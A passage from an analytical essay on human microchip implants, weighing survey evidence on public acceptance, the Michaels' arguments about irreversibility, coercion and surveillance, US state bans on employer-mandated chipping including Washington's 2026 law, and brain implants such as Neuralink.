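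Perakslis and Michael also found that Millennials, born from 1981 to 2000, were more likely to say yes than older owners. This finding is less certain, because 62 of the 92 Millennials were Indian. If Millennials had said yes at the average rate for their countries, about 29 would have done so, and 31 did. Age alone does not explain India's result, since it would predict at most about 31 yes answers from the Indian owners, and 46 said yes. Country therefore seems to matter more than generation in this sample.

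The authors point out that security fears were high in India at the time, and that small business owners may be unusually willing to take risks. The respondents might also be the ones introducing chips at work, so their views are a poor guide to those of the staff who would have the implants.

### Students, the public and interested companies

In 2005 Christine Perakslis and Robert Wolk asked 141 American college students how willing they would be to have a chip implanted to reduce identity theft, save their lives in an emergency or increase national security (published 2006). The shares unwilling were 55%, 42% and 50% respectively. When Perakslis repeated the questions in 2010, they had fallen to 33%, 22% and 34%, though on identity theft the neutral share grew more than the willing share. Each question named a benefit but no drawback, which probably raised willingness in both years. The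 change over time is therefore more informative than either year's figures, provided the two groups of students were otherwise alike.

People may also approve of chips for others that they would not accept themselves. In a 2005 online survey of 100 Australians by Johnston and the Michaels, most respondents were "not concerned" about criminals being tracked with implants, but 65% were highly or extremely concerned about a government body using RFID to collect data on them. Michael included the result in a table of surveys in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). Some of the 530 people in the Michaels' 2013 Greek survey wanted implants for prisoners or terrorists but not for themselves. Both surveys were small and online, so the percentages may not hold for either country. The double standard still matters for policy, because a majority could support compulsory chips for an unpopular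 group without being willing to carry one.

Michael's warning about companies with vested interests is easiest to judge by comparing survey answers about convenience and payment. In the Greek survey, 2% would get an implant for convenience. BITKOM, a German technology industry lobby group, found that 5% would accept one to make shopping easier, and Lloyds Bank found that 7% of British adults expected to pay with one. The credit card company Visa, working with the University of Technology Sydney, reported 25% for Australia. Visa's figure is higher largely because it includes everyone who was at least "slightly interested". The consultancy PwC reported 70% in a survey of 10,000 people, but it asked about treatments to enhance the brain and body for a better job. Respondents were probably thinking of drugs, as a comment quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests.

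Sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, since BITKOM and Lloyds also had commercial interests but reported low figures. Question wording seems to matter at least as much. Michael is an interested party too, as a prominent critic of implants. Her Greek results were still unpublished in 2017, and a larger survey of 4,000 people in five countries, which she and M.G. Michael ran in early 2013, had not yet been analysed.

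Respondents in these surveys are more willing to accept implants for medical uses. In Greece 35% would consider an implant for prosthetic healthcare, and in Germany 16% would accept one so that emergency services could reach them faster. Sales have not clearly followed this preference. VeriMed failed commercially, while later chips with little medical purpose sold to thousands of people. The surveys and the sales are compatible, because a chip that only points to a medical record is much less useful than a prosthesis, and a few thousand enthusiasts are too few to noticeably affect a national survey.

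In *Are we Ready to Use Microchip Implants?* (2021), Žnidaršič, Baggia and colleagues analysed 804 complete responses to an online questionnaire in three European countries, using a statistical model that estimates the links among several attitudes at once. People who thought implants useful and easy to use, and who trusted them, were more likely to intend to use one. Trust depended on views about privacy and the safety of the technology, and people who worried about pain and health tended to see implants as less useful. The pattern was similar in all three countries except on health. The study used a convenience sample, and a survey taken at a single time can't establish that trust causes willingness. It also measured intention rather than use, and people may find an implant less useful than they expected once they try it, as Sjöström did.

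Answers to open questions can show what people mean by trust. In *Modeling Subcutaneous Microchip Implant Acceptance in the General Population*, a woman aged 65 to 79 listed privacy, cybersecurity and an "overall creepiness factor" among her concerns. She also asked who would control the chip, a question Graafstra settled for himself by programming his own readers.

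## The argument about irreversibility and coercion

Control of the chip is also central to the Michaels' ethical case against implants. Their 2012 chapter on the Baja Beach Club and CityWatcher lists five problems. An implant is permanent, and its bearer depends on someone else to remove it and has only a limited understanding of what it does. It is also insecure, and others can implant it in people who cannot freely consent. The chapter then describes how voluntary chips could become impossible to refuse.

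### Five problems with a chip under the skin

The VeriChip's coating made it hard to remove, whereas hobbyists such as Graafstra use shallower chips that come out more easily. The objection that people can have their chips removed is therefore correct for many implants, but it doesn't help anyone with an old VeriChip. Some newer implants have to be replaced regularly. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* (Heffernan, Vetere and Chang, 2022) describes a service that turns the chip from a small bank card into an implant 37 mm long and 8 mm wide. The implant is too big for a needle, so someone has to cut the skin with a scalpel, and it needs replacing when the card expires. If each card lasted five years, a person who paid this way for 20 years would need four implants.

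People with implants depend on others for more than surgery. A speaker quoted in the National Press Foundation's *Beyond Smartwatches and Pacemakers, New Devices Collect Biometric Data with Patchy Regulation* asked whether people may modify a device inside them, and what would then happen to the software licence and warranty. The owner of a faulty phone can take it to another repairer or throw it away, but someone with an implant has fewer choices, particularly if the only firm that can update it has closed.

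Bearers also have little way of knowing what their chips are doing. A simple passive chip gives no signal when a reader picks up its number. Dangerous Things states that no agency has tested or certified its products for use inside the body, though buyers may assume that a regulator has checked them. People can also overestimate what implants can do. Graafstra grew up among people who thought the chips would end up controlling humanity by satellite, and he believed it too for quite some time.

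An employer can cancel a cloned implant's number as quickly as a cloned card's. But replacing the card takes a minute, while an employee with an implant may need a second chip unless the first is rewritable. More secure chips reduce the risk of cloning. According to Heffernan and colleagues, contactless bank cards are secure enough that no one can copy one onto an ordinary injected chip.

Better engineering can't solve the problem of consent. Even if a chip were secure, well understood and easy to remove, implanting it in a prisoner who had no real chance to refuse would still wrong them. Michael told Coda Story that she fears people will justify control as care, telling someone who has dementia or is in prison that an implant is for their own good. However, the same complaint applies to a locked ankle bracelet, which can restrict people's freedom without being put inside them. One of her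 own examples is the Western Australian police, who bought $3 million worth of anklets for people who broke Covid-19 quarantine.

### The black box and the limits of what it records

The Michaels call an implant a "black box beneath the skin", meaning a flight recorder. The implant's log could settle disputes about what someone did.

A passive chip keeps no log itself, so it makes a poor flight recorder. A pacemaker is much closer to one. In a 2017 Ohio case, prosecutors charged Ross Compton with aggravated arson and insurance fraud after a fire. Investigators obtained his heart rate, heart rhythm and pacemaker demand from around the time of the fire. Collecting the data took some of Compton's time but didn't require surgery. The data contradicted his account, and a judge ruled that prosecutors could use it at trial. Compton died before an appeals court could rule, so the case set no precedent,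 the National Press Foundation reports.

The case supports Michael's concern because the pacemaker treated a heart condition, and a patient who needs one can't realistically avoid the recording by declining the device. In *Implantable Medical Device Tells All*, Michael (2017) recounts making a related complaint about telephone and internet records. She told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the country's data retention laws amounted to blanket surveillance of residents and visitors. The laws required service providers to keep records for up to two years in case the authorities later suspected a crime.

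Uberveillance is the Michaels' term for constant surveillance of a person's identity, location and condition, in its ultimate form by devices inside the body. Katina Michael calls it "Big Brother on the inside looking out". Her main criticism is that even a detailed record leaves a lot to interpretation. A heart rate, for example, doesn't show who started a fire. She argues that such a system could be everywhere without providing complete knowledge, because it infers what people are doing instead of asking them.

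As an illustration, she supposes that people's habits might let the system guess correctly 95% of the time. At that rate, a system that made 40 guesses a day about someone would get two wrong, and after a year that person's file would contain about 730 false entries.

A classroom exercise in which Michael gave students her satellite data suggests how such errors can survive. The students asked her how she had got to Derby and back, though she had never gone there, and by her account nobody questioned the data. But she had asked them to work out what she had been doing, which encouraged them to take the data as true. A detective might be more sceptical. The Derby error was also easy to disprove, whereas an error that put her in the house next door would be much harder to notice.

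### Phones, cameras and combined systems

Heffernan and colleagues argue that people's fears about implants are out of proportion to what the devices can do. Passive chips can't track people's movements, unlike the smartphones people willingly carry. Employers' RFID badges can be read from further away than implants because their antennas are larger, yet the badges attract almost no ethical debate.

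They are right about live tracking, although chip readers can still log someone's movements. They go too far in saying that battery-powered tags are too large to insert. They mention in their own article a custom-made implant that sent the user's temperature to a phone by Bluetooth every five seconds. A device like that reveals much more than a door chip, especially if the phone also records its location.

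Michael's biohacker friends, who modify their own bodies with technology, tell her that forced chipping matters less than existing surveillance through cameras, facial recognition, web tracking and fitness trackers that could set insurance premiums. In her 2018 editorial in Technology and Society, she replies that they should wait until "all of these are applied together". Combining such data allows new inferences, which can be wrong. If a door log shows that an employee reached the fourth floor at nine and a fitness tracker shows a racing pulse, someone who has both might infer that the employee was nervous about a meeting, when the actual cause was climbing the stairs because the lift was broken.

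But this is mainly an argument against combining records, and it would apply even if nobody had an implant. Michael's own examples include Alibaba's use of facial recognition for payments at KFC in China and a Baidu trial that used it to predict customers' orders. Neither required a chip, and a person's face, like an implant, is always with them. A passive chip would add only another identifying number to the records, while an implant with sensors would add information from inside the body that a camera can't easily get.

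Heffernan and colleagues also ask why so many people believe that chips can track them. They suggest science fiction, vivid stories, press coverage and mental shortcuts, such as judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that these explanations need testing. One study they cite gives only weak support for blaming the press. Of 38 articles about companies that offered implants to staff, 28% made mostly negative arguments and 26% mostly positive ones. The coercion argument doesn't depend on the mistaken belief about tracking, because employees who must accept a chip to keep their jobs have lost a choice even if the chip only opens a door.

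### From volunteers to compulsion

The coercion argument has five steps:

1. People choose implants for themselves.
2. Authorities and carers use them on prisoners and dependent patients.
3. Services begin to assume that everyone has a chip.
4. People who refuse are shut out of those services.
5. Chips become compulsory.

"Compulsory" can cover several kinds of pressure. Force means implanting someone who objects, or punishing those who refuse. Social pressure leaves people free to refuse but makes it uncomfortable, as when the boss and most colleagues have chips. The CityWatcher employee who agreed after her colleagues had gone first may have felt this pressure, or she may have found their experience reassuring. Loss of access can put pressure on people without any threat or disapproval, for example when a station gate stops accepting anything but a chip.

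Ip, Michael and Michael (2008) raised some of the same questions in an earlier scenario in *The social implications of humancentric chip implants*. They based it on case studies of a British researcher, a hobbyist and a family who got their chips from a company. They asked whether chips would divide upper and lower social classes and who would decide who gets one. They left open whether widespread use would harm society or be "just another techno-cultural change". Everyone in the three case studies had wanted a chip, so the cases help to explain voluntary use but offer little evidence about how compulsion would begin.

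People have clearly chosen to get implants voluntarily. The best evidence that compulsory use could follow comes from surveys in which people approved of implants for prisoners that they would not accept themselves. But survey approval does not mean that prisons will adopt implants, and an ankle bracelet would be more useful for tracking prisoners than a passive chip.

Services that assume everyone has a chip are still a remote prospect. Ordinary injected chips don't meet the technical standard for bank cards, so the Baja Beach Club and Epicenter used closed payment systems, which deduct money from a member's balance as a gift card does. Heffernan and colleagues doubt that banks would see much benefit in supporting implants when demand is so low. They also describe a newer implant from Walletmor that can make payments in the European Union, but shops that accept it have no obvious reason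 to stop accepting cards.

The step from common use to excluding people without implants is more plausible. No law made people buy smartphones, yet someone without one can now struggle to use some banks or pay for parking because nearly everyone else has one. Implants would probably need to become similarly common before a business could turn away customers who lacked them without losing much business.

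### What the state laws forbid

American states have legislated mainly against employers forcing workers to have implants. In March, Fortune (2026) listed 13 states with such laws: four in the West (California, Montana, Nevada and Utah), four in the Midwest (Indiana, Missouri, North Dakota and Wisconsin), four in the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma), and New Hampshire. Washington became the 14th when its governor signed House Bill 2303 on 11 March, and the law took effect on 11 June. Other counts differ. LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) counts "at least 11" states before Washington, while Heffernan and colleagues count 17, including Rhode Island.

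Ohio, CityWatcher's home state, is not on Fortune's list, so the ban proposed there is probably not in force. The ban would stop employers from requiring employees to have an RFID tag inserted. Employers could still offer chips, praise the staff who accepted and quietly promote them first.

Wisconsin's experience shows the limits of a ban on forced chipping. The state had banned the practice for about a decade when Three Square Market began offering chips to its staff there in 2017. The company also offered a wristband, so it was not forcing anyone, and the ban did not help staff who felt uncomfortable about being in the minority that declined.

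Washington's law goes further. Employers may not request, require or coerce a worker or job applicant to accept an implant, and workers can sue for damages, including punitive ones. Medical devices are exempt. The ban on requests matters because people can find it hard to refuse someone who controls their pay. The law is less clear on whether an open offer to all staff, like Three Square Market's, counts as a request. Washington State House Democrats' *With Senate approval of Thomas' bill, Washington is one step closer to* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting employers from "offering or requiring" participation. But the findings at the start of Washington State Legislature's *AN ACT Relating to prohibiting employers from microchipping employees* (2026) refer to employers who "require or coerce" invasive procedures, which is narrower.

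The law also applies only to employers, so it would not stop a bank or railway from accepting nothing but chips, even though that would exclude people just as effectively.

Some legislators have also wanted to ban voluntary implants. Skip Daly proposed this in Nevada in 2019, citing fears about tracking. Heffernan and colleagues object that such a ban would restrict people's control over their own bodies. This is a good objection to a total ban, but it hardly applies to Washington's law, which lets people get a chip on their own initiative.

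### The forecast for 2025

The Michaels' 2012 chapter forecast that getting an implant in 2025 would be like buying an iPhone, but that did not happen. According to *Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt about Human Microchips*, from the Washington, DC think tank CSIS, more than 50,000 people worldwide have chosen to have a chip, over 4,000 of them in Sweden. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, so even if the true number of implantees were ten times higher, it would still be less than a day's iPhone sales.

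American legislators were still treating workplace chipping as a future problem in 2026. Brianna Thomas, who sponsored Washington's bill, said that microchipping "isn't prevalent yet". The bill passed the House 87 to 6 and the Senate unanimously, although the news site MyNorthwest reported that compulsory chipping at work did not exist in the United States.

Heffernan and colleagues criticise another forecast, from the 2008 study of Graafstra that Michael co-wrote, which predicted that people would be using battery-powered implants "before too long". They see it as an example of researchers going beyond their data, and in this case the criticism is fair. The failure of the iPhone forecast weakens the coercion argument in particular, because businesses are unlikely to exclude people without chips while almost nobody has one. Exclusion could still be harmful if chips became common.

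### Brain implants and devices people can take off

Michael has briefly extended her argument to brain implants. In the interview with Coda Story, she named Elon Musk's Neuralink as a clear example of technology moving into the body, but said it was "really late in the game" because companies had been testing implants since about 1998. She also said that embedding a device makes it easier to manipulate and control people. At the time of the interview, Neuralink was under investigation over its treatment of animals. It first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, in a trial for people with paralysis.

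Brain implants raise some of the same concerns as identification chips, including removal, dependence and consent. Someone with a brain implant needs a surgeon to take it out and a company to keep it working, and the company may close, as the Baja Beach Club did. A severely paralysed patient's consent is a concern because the patient may rely for daily care on the same people who recommend the implant.

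The comparison fails because the devices do different things. Neuralink's implant has a battery, records brain activity and transmits data wirelessly, so it is much closer to the Michaels' black box than a passive chip is. Its possible benefits are also much greater, because a person who cannot move may have no equally good way to control a computer, whereas a key ring can open the same door as a chip in the hand.

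Michael expects the boundary between treatment and enhancement to blur. In Technology and Society she noted that Cochlear, which makes hearing implants, had described using them to deliver music straight to the ear, and that the device maker Medtronic foresaw a sensor implanted in everyone. If she is right, people could accept an implant for a medical reason and later find it being used for other purposes. Their original consent would then be weak evidence that they accept the new uses.

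Michael told Coda Story that many people in her research thought it best to keep technology outside the body, where they could take it off for a day. She agrees, arguing that someone else can still track an implant remotely after its user has switched it off. This is wrong about passive chips, which transmit nothing when no reader is near, but it is a more reasonable worry about a powered implant that its maker can reach over a network. The owner of a door chip loses very little by keeping it outside the body, because a wristband does the same job. A paralysed patient who refused a brain implant for the same reason might have to give up the treatment.
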